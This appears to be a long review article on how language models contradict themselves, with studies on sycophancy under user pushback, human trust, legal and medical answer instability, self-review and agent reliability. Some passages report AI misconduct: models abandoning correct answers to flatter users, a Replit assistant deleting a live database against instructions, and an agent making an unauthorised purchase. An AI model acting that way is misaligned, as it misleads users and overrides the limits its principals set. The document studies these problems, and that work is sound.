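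Arguing was less effective than repetition with most of the models. In a second experiment, the researchers used a sequence of 33 prompts that went from calm disagreement to insults. GPT-3.5's rate of affirming falsehoods fell from 12.3% to 2.6%, as Inc. Russia reports, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%. DeepSeek-R1 often replied with sarcasm, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether it had agreed. When the researchers later showed the models their mistakes and asked them to reconsider, four corrected all of their mistakes, but GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%.

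The UNESCO and UCL researchers found a much larger effect on climate questions. The 15 models they tested answered neutral questions correctly about 90% of the time. When the researchers disputed the correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and every model eventually endorsed some false claims. Some agreed, for example, that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

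News outlets disagree about what another of the report's figures means. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* says that eight out of ten models changed their answers when users mildly disagreed. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, eight out of ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Hindustan Times could give the impression that models abandoned correct answers eight times out of ten. That last reading can't be right if the figure comes from the same test as the fall in accuracy, because accuracy would have dropped by about 72 points (80% of 90). IBTimes UK's version fits the other numbers. It would mean that the first mild objection turned roughly 25 to 28 answers in every 100 from right to wrong.

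A mild objection did more damage in London than 50 repetitions did in Arizona, probably partly because the falsehoods were different. The Arizona statements included some that hardly anyone would accept, such as "cheese is green", and the models there were more likely to affirm obscure claims than obvious nonsense. The UNESCO and UCL researchers also invented plausible-sounding claims about climate science. Being misled by an invented finding is a different failing from giving way to a user who offers no evidence. Models are not especially good at weighing real evidence either. In the researchers' tests, they were only 71 to 77% accurate at judging whether a piece of evidence supported or refuted a scientific claim.

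If a test disputes only correct answers, a model that never changes its answers will get a perfect score, even though it would also never accept a correction. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models with both misleading and corrective arguments. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of hard exam questions was only 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion, but a fair assessment would also consider how often it accepted valid corrections.

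Other experiments differ on how much a challenge helps. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), up to 50% of initially wrong answers changed by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% of initially right ones, though a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without any content turned right answers into wrong ones, while neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. Its experiments also separated the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the answer the user proposed. For short factual questions, nearly all of the persuasion came from the proposed answer. A user who says "I think it's Sydney" is therefore more likely to mislead a model about the capital of Australia than one who says "I think you're wrong".

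A model can also respond to pressure by expressing uncertainty. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts these cases separately from changes to a wrong answer. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced several kinds of shift towards the user's mistaken belief, but sometimes made models more likely to move from a correct answer to uncertainty. Replacing a correct answer with "I'm not certain" doesn't contradict it, but the user still loses the correct answer.

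### How much consistency is it fair to expect?

In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox, which shows how a careful author can have good reasons to hold beliefs that can't all be true. The author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but also writes in the preface that some errors must remain, because long books nearly always contain mistakes. If the preface is right, at least one of the claims is false.

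Probabilities show why the author's position is reasonable. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author should therefore be 99% confident in each claim and about 95% confident that at least one is false. These probabilities are coherent, and a conflict arises only when the author turns them into flat statements.

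A model that writes a 300-claim report and then warns that it may contain mistakes is in the same position. Training the model to remove the conflict would make it either deny that it makes mistakes or leave out claims that are very probably true.

This defence works for a book but not for a pair of answers. If *n* claims can't all be true, their probabilities of being false add up to at least 100%, so the average claim has at least a 1/*n* chance of being false. For the 300 claims and the preface, that minimum is only about 0.3%, so the author can be very confident in all of them. For two contradictory answers, it is 50%. A model that says yes and no to the same question should have had no more than 50% confidence in at least one of those answers, and it should have expressed some doubt.

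People contradict themselves too. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise save nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same choice described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although its outcome was the same.

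We still consult people despite results like this, so it would be strange to demand perfect consistency from a model before using it. There are two good replies to this argument. The first is that a widely used model repeats its faults on a scale that no person can match. Suppose 1,000 patients describe a symptom with the same unusual phrase, which 5% of doctors would misinterpret. If the patients go to many different doctors, about 50 will get bad advice, and a second opinion will usually correct it. If they all ask one model that misinterprets the phrase, all 1,000 could get bad advice, and asking again may not help. The model could still be as accurate as the doctors on average, if it correctly interprets other phrases that some doctors don't.

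The second reply is that people often consult a model because humans make mistakes. A hospital that buys a system to catch its doctors' errors gains little if the system is as easily swayed by wording as the doctors are.

A model doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to be acceptable. A developer who finds that a model misunderstands a phrase may be able to fix it for every user at once, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor at once. How consistent a model needs to be should also depend on what the user would do without it. Someone who can't get to a doctor might reasonably accept a less consistent model than a hospital with many specialists should.

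## Do people trust a model less when its answers conflict?

How much people trust a model and how trustworthy it is can change independently. Trustworthiness is a property of the model and depends mainly on how often it is right, but people can trust a model that is usually wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to make yourself vulnerable to another party, and distinguishes it from reliance, which means acting on that party's advice. Someone can distrust a model and still follow its advice because they have nothing better.

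A contradiction is evidence about a model's trustworthiness, but it can affect a user's trust only if the user sees it. Chatbots normally show one answer at a time. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one question of the erratic model described earlier, which is wrong at random 10% of the time. About 100 get a wrong answer, but nobody sees a contradiction. If those 100 people asked the same question again, about 90 would get the right answer and see that the two answers conflict.

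People may have no reason to ask again after the first answer. Kim, Wu and colleagues collected two answers about HTTPS from Claude Opus 4.7 that conflicted but were both rated highly, so a person who got either one might have stopped there. They warn that conflicting security advice can confuse people and weaken their protective habits, but this can happen only to someone who has seen both answers.

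People also differ in how often they check a model's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and let them consult any other source. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mostly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. The users most likely to discover a contradiction may therefore be those who already trusted the model least.

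Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Consulting a second system can reveal a disagreement that people would not see using only the first, but those who thought to do this may also have been better at the task.

### Unreliable models that nobody notices

Hidden contradictions might not matter if people could sense in other ways that a model was unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with one group, half the time with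 another and never with the third. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. That last group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them had just followed it. (The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.)

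In the second experiment, which left out the feedback, models with good and bad records were about equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues had expected students to pick up indirect signs of unreliability, such as contradictions in a model's answers. Over the whole series, which included questions that people felt surer about, people with feedback followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. People without feedback followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors.

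These experiments weren't designed to produce contradictions. The model had instructions to defend one answer in each conversation, and it discussed each question only once. Users might more easily notice that a model is unreliable if it changed its answer in front of them.

### A contradiction inside one response

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when users do see a contradiction. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those.

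When participants noticed a contradiction, they often asked more questions. One had to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded in 2007. ChatGPT dated the car first to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant questioned it for three more rounds and got the right answer.

Agreement between answers, by contrast, made some participants more confident. When they repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, they kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had said the same thing several times, so a model that repeated a mistake would reassure them in the same way.

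For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 308 American adults and gave each of them eight factual questions with two possible answers. Every question came with a prepared response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly.

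Half of the responses included an explanation. The researchers had collected 12 explanations for wrong answers from ChatGPT, and 3 of them happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half.

| Theta's wrong answer came with | Responses | Participant agreed with it | Participant answered correctly |
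|---|---|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| A contradictory explanation | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| No explanation | 616 | 73.2% | 26.8% |

(The last row averages the published results for responses with and without links to sources.)

Agreement was 13.6 percentage points lower when the explanation contradicted itself, and accuracy was almost twice as high. Even so, about seven in ten people still accepted the answer. Agreement differed by only 3.5 points from when there was no explanation, which could easily be chance with 155 responses in the smaller group. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people much more sceptical than they would have been of an answer alone.

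Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for three particular questions, and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. All three explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer. One, for example, wrongly claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Some participants may have used the figures without being troubled by the conflict. A user who gets "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another has no such facts to help decide which to believe.

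The experiment also can't show whether a contradiction would make people less likely to accept a correct answer, because none of the explanations for correct answers contained one.

### Conflicting answers side by side

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested a situation closer to that of a user who asks the same question twice. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages written with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale and answered three comprehension questions, including one about the country.

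People rated the AI as less capable when its passages conflicted. Lee and colleagues estimate the drop in perceived capacity at 0.16 standard deviations overall, 0.18 with two passages and 0.13 with three. They also report that conflict raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations overall and 0.11 with two passages, but had no significant effect with three. They suggest that a third passage gave people too much to read and that many went with the majority.

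The evidence that conflicting passages improve comprehension is much weaker than the evidence that they lower perceived capacity. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the share of passages that were correct. That adjustment can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share of correct passages, because passages in this experiment conflicted exactly when some were correct and others weren't. Someone who read two conflicting passages had seen the right answer, unlike someone who read two that both wrongly said Germany.

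Changes in people's answers are easier to interpret. The next table shows how many participants switched to the AI's answer, among those whose first answer differed from the one that all or most of the passages gave.

| | AI's majority answer was right | AI's majority answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

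Conflicting answers made people less willing to switch to the AI's majority answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. This kept some people from making a mistake and others from correcting one. The groups are small, but there is no sign that the conflict helped people tell good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its participants received an AI's overall advice, in some conditions with separate advice based on each type of input. People rightly followed or rightly rejected the AI in 61.8% of decisions with overall advice alone, 63.1% with the separate advice added, and 66.9% with explanations as well. The extra information led people to follow the AI more often but didn't make them better at distinguishing its correct advice from its mistakes. Following the AI more often was enough to improve the results because it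 was right 75% of the time.

Relying less on a model when its answers conflict therefore helps only if those answers are wrong unusually often. On the research hypotheses discussed earlier, GPT-5 mini was right only slightly more than half the time when its answers varied, so a user who ignored it in those cases would lose little. But a user who distrusted everything it said after seeing one conflict would lose many correct answers.

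Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people either one or ten of GPT-4's answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant change in trust, but with so few participants they could have missed one. In interviews, some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability, but one took the differences as a sign of extensive knowledge.

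One of their questions also shows why it is risky to go with the majority. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Keira is the oldest child in her family while Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so only Clarissa has an older brother. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, and some of those went on to contradict themselves. A reader who counted only the opening sentences would have been quite confident in the wrong answer.

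### Losing trust over style

People can also lose trust because of differences unrelated to accuracy. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026), 31 graduate students at Purdue University answered 16 verbal reasoning questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The students thought a chatbot was helping them, but the researchers were sending them prepared responses in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, long explanations, badly organised lists and vague hints.

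Afterwards, the students rated on five-point scales how often they had noticed inconsistencies and how much these had affected their trust. The two ratings were positively correlated (0.617). Students who noticed more inconsistency also tended to feel that it had harmed their learning more (0.499). But neither the inconsistency they noticed nor its reported effect on their trust was significantly related to the share of questions they got right, which averaged 74%.

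Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency threatens trust more than performance, and that people might abandon a useful tool because of it. That may be true, but their evidence is limited. All the students saw all four styles, so there was no comparison group that saw consistent responses. The trust question was also specifically about the effect of inconsistencies, so students who had noticed none had little reason to report any effect, which would produce some correlation by itself. With 31 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and accuracy.

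The students' other answers suggest that "inconsistency" may not have been their main complaint. Of the 29 who said what had made the responses hard to understand, 86% chose poor organisation and 48% chose inconsistency. A chatbot could annoy these students by mixing bullet points with long paragraphs, even if its answers were all correct. If its style were uniform, it could give two students contradictory answers without either noticing.

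### Longer use and higher stakes

All of these experiments were short, and participants lost nothing by making a bad decision. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the task for a fixed payment. Lee and colleagues studied a single exchange about Nobel prizes. A patient deciding whether to stop taking a medicine has much more reason to check an answer, but may be less able to judge which of two conflicting answers is right.

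People who see a few contradictions over months of use might learn when to check a model, or they might get used to the contradictions. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from users who were asked how experiences with hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a model) had affected their trust. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some said their trust depended on how important the question was. These are self-reports, though, and may not match what people do. The students who rejected the always-wrong model in a questionnaire had still followed its advice.

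The experiments also leave out the most ordinary kind of contradiction, in which a user gets conflicting answers on different days and has to remember the first to notice the conflict. Lee and colleagues showed the answers side by side, which makes conflicts much easier to spot, so the drop in perceived capacity they measured may be larger than the drop in everyday use.

### Hiding the conflict

A company that wants users to trust its chatbot has an incentive to remove visible contradictions, even if the errors behind them remain. Suppose it stores the erratic model's first answer to each question and gives that answer to everyone who asks later. Users would no longer see conflicting answers to repeated questions, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that they would think more highly of the model, even though it would still be wrong about 10% of the time.

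The change would also remove a useful warning. A user who got a wrong answer and asked again would see the same answer and probably feel more confident in it, as some people did after hearing ChatGPT repeat itself.

If a chatbot's answers are factually correct and differ only in formatting, a uniform layout could prevent unwarranted distrust.

Showing users more of a model's uncertainty does not always improve their judgement. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. These people said they relied more on the AI, including its own account of where it might be wrong.

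## What harm do contradictory answers do in law, medicine and automated systems?

Often, conflicting answers go to different people, such as two patients with the same symptoms, or a program acts on an answer before anyone reads it. The harm then depends on who receives the answer, whether they can check it, and whether anyone can undo the result.

Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which nobody acted on the answers. These tests measure how often models contradict themselves on work that resembles real cases, but any harm to clients, patients or customers is inferred from those rates.

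### Deciding the same case twice

The Supreme Court of Virginia once removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a difficult child custody case by tossing a coin. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares language models to him because chance also affects their answers in hard cases.

Researchers built 500 questions from decisions of US federal appeals courts in which two judges outvoted a third. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, three for the facts and one for each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked three models from 2024 which party should win. They put every question to each model 20 times at temperature zero and called a model unstable on a question if even one answer differed.

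| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Chance that two runs conflict | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

The third column is calculated from the second. If 19 of the 20 answers agree, 10% of the possible pairs conflict, and if the answers split ten to ten, 53% do. On many questions, only a few of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers differed, so their figures are probably well below the top of the range. The researchers also tested o1 itself on 50 of the questions, and it gave conflicting answers on 14 (28%).

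A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an analysis of language models in legal practice, argues that identical questions should get identical answers, but that more than one answer may be viable where the law allows several approaches, and the user then has to investigate each of them.

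Courts should treat like cases alike, and a model that gives opposite answers to the same case breaks this principle even if its reasoning is sound both times. Human courts fall short too, since the judges in these 500 cases disagreed with each other and a different panel might well have reached the opposite decision. But an appeals court's decision influences later cases, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme note that it shifts the law in favour of people in the winner's position. A model that starts afresh each time isn't guided by its earlier answers, so its answers to identical disputes stay equally open to chance.

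Consistency would make such a model fairer without making it a good judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable of the three, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than random guessing would have.

The rates are probably lower for routine legal questions, since the researchers chose cases that had divided judges. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also points out that the task involves weighing every issue in a case, whereas lawyers and judges often need help with something narrower, such as the meaning of one phrase.

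A lawyer can check a model's answer against the statutes and earlier decisions, so a contradiction may only waste some time. The harm is greater if the lawyer asks once, gets a confident prediction and relies on it to advise a client to reject a settlement. Someone without a lawyer is less able to check the answer. The harm would be greatest if a court or an arbitration service let the model decide, because the losing side would be bound by the result and might never learn that another run would have produced the opposite one.

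### Medical advice that depends on typing style

In medicine, one of two conflicting answers is often much more dangerous than the other. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether models change their advice when a patient's message changes in medically irrelevant ways. They used 61 questions attached to summaries of cancer patients' records, which GPT-4 had written, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions for which the patient's sex mattered.

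They altered each message in nine ways, including swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors and making the language more dramatic. Four models answered the original and altered messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. The researchers then extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a test.

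The models' advice also varied when the researchers repeated the same message, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table gives the remaining increases, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home. The last column covers cases in which the model switched to home care although a clinician had judged that the patient needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice about home care changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
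|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Across all nine changes, wrong switches to home care rose by about 4 percentage points on average. If a model answered 1,000 such messages for a clinic without supervision, about 40 more patients would be wrongly told to stay at home. This is an inference from the test, and nobody has counted such patients.

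Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the extra mistakes. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients when messages contained extra spaces.

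The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for spacing and capitals. Simple program rules changed the spacing and capitals, which contain no medical information. The smaller Llama 3 model rewrote the messages to change their tone, and a patient who sounds less sure about a symptom may have given a doctor less information. The same model classified all the answers, although the researchers checked samples of its work by hand.

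In a second experiment, the researchers took 1,333 cases, mostly from medical licensing exams, and had the models diagnose them in several formats, including simulated conversations with a patient. This time accuracy fell by about 7% on average, regardless of format.

Doctors may cope better with such changes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the same changes had not affected human clinicians' accuracy in follow-up work. That work was still under review at the time, and the four models in the original study are now old.

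Earlier parts of a conversation can also influence a medical decision. *Same Facts, Different Updates* had models estimate which of two patients should get a medical resource, then presented the case again with one extra sentence about a patient. Whether a model could see its earlier answer affected how it responded to the same facts. A hospital could therefore get different allocations from the same records depending on how a programmer set up the conversation.

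The harm from these contradictions depends heavily on whether a clinician reads the answer first. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, uses GPT-4 to help staff write to patients. A clinician who reviews a draft can check it against the patient's message and spot dangerous advice, although a busy one may miss it. When a patient writes directly to a chatbot, no clinician checks the answer.

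### Models that grade answers

Developers also use models to mark exams, assess scientific papers and compare other models. In the earlier example, GPT-4 named 9 as the correct answer to a maths problem, then listed 9 among the incorrect answers. Ahn and Yin call this prompt-reverse inconsistency and measured it in six models.

They compare two sets: the answers that the model selects as correct, and the answers left over after removing those it selects as incorrect. If the sets are identical, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

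100 × (1 − 2 × shared answers / total size of the two sets).

In the GPT-4 example, the first set contains only 9 and the second contains 7 and 8. They share nothing, so the score is 100. If GPT-4 had rejected 7, 10 and 11, the second set would have been 8 and 9. The sets would then share one answer and their sizes would add up to three, giving a score of 33.

GPT-4 had the lowest average score, at 40.0, followed by Qwen 2.5 at 60.2. The other four models scored between 68.7 and 79.6. Four of the six did worst on a task designed to resemble peer review, in which they had to pick the right equation for a gap in a scientific paper.

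The published scores count omissions as well as contradictions, so they probably overstate how often a model accepts and rejects the same answer. A score of 40 does not mean that GPT-4 contradicted itself on 40% of the questions. In the second version of the example, it would have called 9 correct and never called it incorrect. Its only mistake would have been to leave 8 off the list of wrong answers.

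Ahn and Yin ran the test five times and the scores barely changed, so chance explains little of the problem. Models with higher scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67), although six models are too few to establish this firmly.

An exam candidate's mark could depend on how the examiner worded the instructions. A candidate who answered 9 would pass if the examiner asked GPT-4 for the correct answers and fail if the examiner asked for the incorrect ones. The candidate sees only the mark, while the examiner can check for the contradiction by asking both ways but has to know that the problem exists. No candidate lost marks in Ahn and Yin's tests, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

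### Systems that check their own output

Some automated systems use the same model to do the work and then review it. A coding agent, for example, may write a change to a program and then check it for mistakes. If the model applies a different standard in the review, it may reject good work or let through a fault it had tried to avoid when writing the change.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig test consistency by asking a model to produce something with a particular property, then asking the same model in a new request whether its output has that property. The two steps agree if the answer is yes. The test needs no answer key because it only compares the model's responses with each other.

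They use 12 tests of this kind. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that the right answer becomes "None of the above", then answers it. In another, the model gives a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, such as choosing 11 as the prime number in a list because 2 and 3 don't divide it, and then judges whether the explanation is incomplete. A third test asks for an example of a concept and a list of the example's attributes. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked and strategically important, among other things, then denied that all the attributes applied.

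A model that guesses on a yes/no test will agree with itself half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this with

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. They tested 10 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. When the task was to give a valid example of a concept, the models agreed with themselves 94% of the time, which is a corrected score of 0.89. For incomplete explanations, the figures were 46% and −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

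Agreement can be low even when the review is correct. A model told to write an incomplete explanation may write a complete one by mistake and then correctly say that nothing is missing. Agreement can also be misleadingly high. In 10 of the 12 tests the consistent answer is always "yes", so a model that approved everything would score perfectly on them. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

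The "dilemma" comes from comparing these scores with medical mistakes. The researchers used 215 clinician-confirmed errors that models had made in simulated consultations. In one, a patient reported high blood sugar and fainting at work, and the model didn't properly look into the fainting or explain how to monitor blood sugar at home. For each model and medical concept, the researchers calculated how many of the known mistakes the model repeated in a similar scenario.

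Models that more often agreed with themselves repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for their accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimate that a 0.1 increase in corrected agreement multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.12, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%. Mancoridis and Hitzig conclude that consistency makes a model easier to build into an automated system, but that more consistent models are more prone to error.

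This is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes. The pattern appears only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones where it made the most mistakes. The comparison therefore rests on ten models at most, which differ in many other ways. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test of incomplete explanations. That makes the result harder to explain, because a model scores well on this test by recognising that its explanation is incomplete, which should help it avoid leaving things out.

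The study gives a good reason not to choose a self-checking system by how often it agrees with itself. Suppose a model writes 100 pieces of code, 10 of them faulty, and then reviews them. If it approves everything, it agrees with itself every time, but all 10 faulty pieces get through. If it catches 6 of the faulty pieces but wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 good ones, it agrees with itself on only 85 pieces, but the share of faulty code among those approved falls from 10% to 4.7%. A review should be judged by whether it rejects the right pieces, which requires an outside check, such as running the code.

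### Agents that have to succeed every time

An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as changing a booking or deleting a file. Companies often want an agent to do the same job correctly for many customers. A common measure of this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all of *k* attempts. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

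The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is almost 100%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes the tests, but it is of little use to an airline that needs the agent to help all eight customers who have the same problem.

Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks scores 90%, while one that fails at random 10% of the time on every task scores 43%. Testers therefore have to run each task several times to tell them apart. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

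If a job has eight steps that must all go right, and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole job has about a 43% chance. In practice, an agent may notice that a step has failed and try again, so the chance of success can be higher.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two collections. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could.

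One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The scores are then averaged over all tasks. An agent that handles a refund request correctly in three of five runs scores only 0.04 for that task. It scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt would average about 0.71 with five runs per task.

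Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably do better on both collections. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. The researchers calculate overall reliability from consistency, resistance to disruptions such as rewording, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. In the airline simulation, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, although recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

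Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Smaller models may also score well because they fail the hardest tasks every time, and repeated failure counts as consistency on this measure.

Agents also tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Two runs that reach the same correct refund by different routes don't contradict each other, but the variation can make it harder for an auditor to verify that the agent followed the rules, or for a company to predict its costs.

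Random errors are more harmful in an agent than in a chatbot that only answers questions, because taking a majority vote over several runs can't undo an action. If an agent has already issued a refund or deleted a file, running it again may repeat the action.

### Harm outside the tests

Some failures have caused people to lose money or data. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who bought a full-price Air Canada ticket to attend a family funeral because the airline's chatbot had told him he could claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him. They also mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's authorisation.

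These cases involve measured harm, but there is no evidence that inconsistency caused it. If Air Canada's chatbot had given every passenger the same wrong answer, it would have been consistent and could have cost the airline far more. Rabanser and colleagues treat the case mainly as a failure to signal uncertainty.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that contradictions do little harm. A passenger who gets a wrong answer can compare it with the airline's policy and complain, but a patient who gets worse advice than someone with the same symptoms will probably never find out, because neither sees the other's answer.

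Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable as people hand over more control to them. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if nobody does. They also say consistency is undesirable in brainstorming, because a tool that suggests the same ideas every time is of little use. The ratings below are rough judgements based on these points and the evidence above.

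| Use | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Need for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Low, since people can discard bad ideas | Easy | Low |
| Writing code that a programmer reviews | Usually low before release | Fairly easy, by running tests | Moderate |
| Legal research for a lawyer | High if the lawyer misses it | Possible but slow | Moderate |
| Deciding a legal dispute | High | Hard, since both outcomes may be defensible | Very high |
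| Drafting replies for a clinician to review | High if the clinician misses it | Fairly easy, if the clinician has time | High |
| Advising patients directly | Very high in an emergency | Hard for most patients | Very high |
| Marking exams | Moderate to high | Easy for the examiner, hard for the candidate | High |
| Reviewing its own output | Depends on the output | Hard without an outside test | High for the standard it applies, low for agreeing with itself |
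| Issuing refunds automatically | Low for one customer, high for thousands | Hard before the money moves | High |

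## What can a deployer do about contradictory answers?

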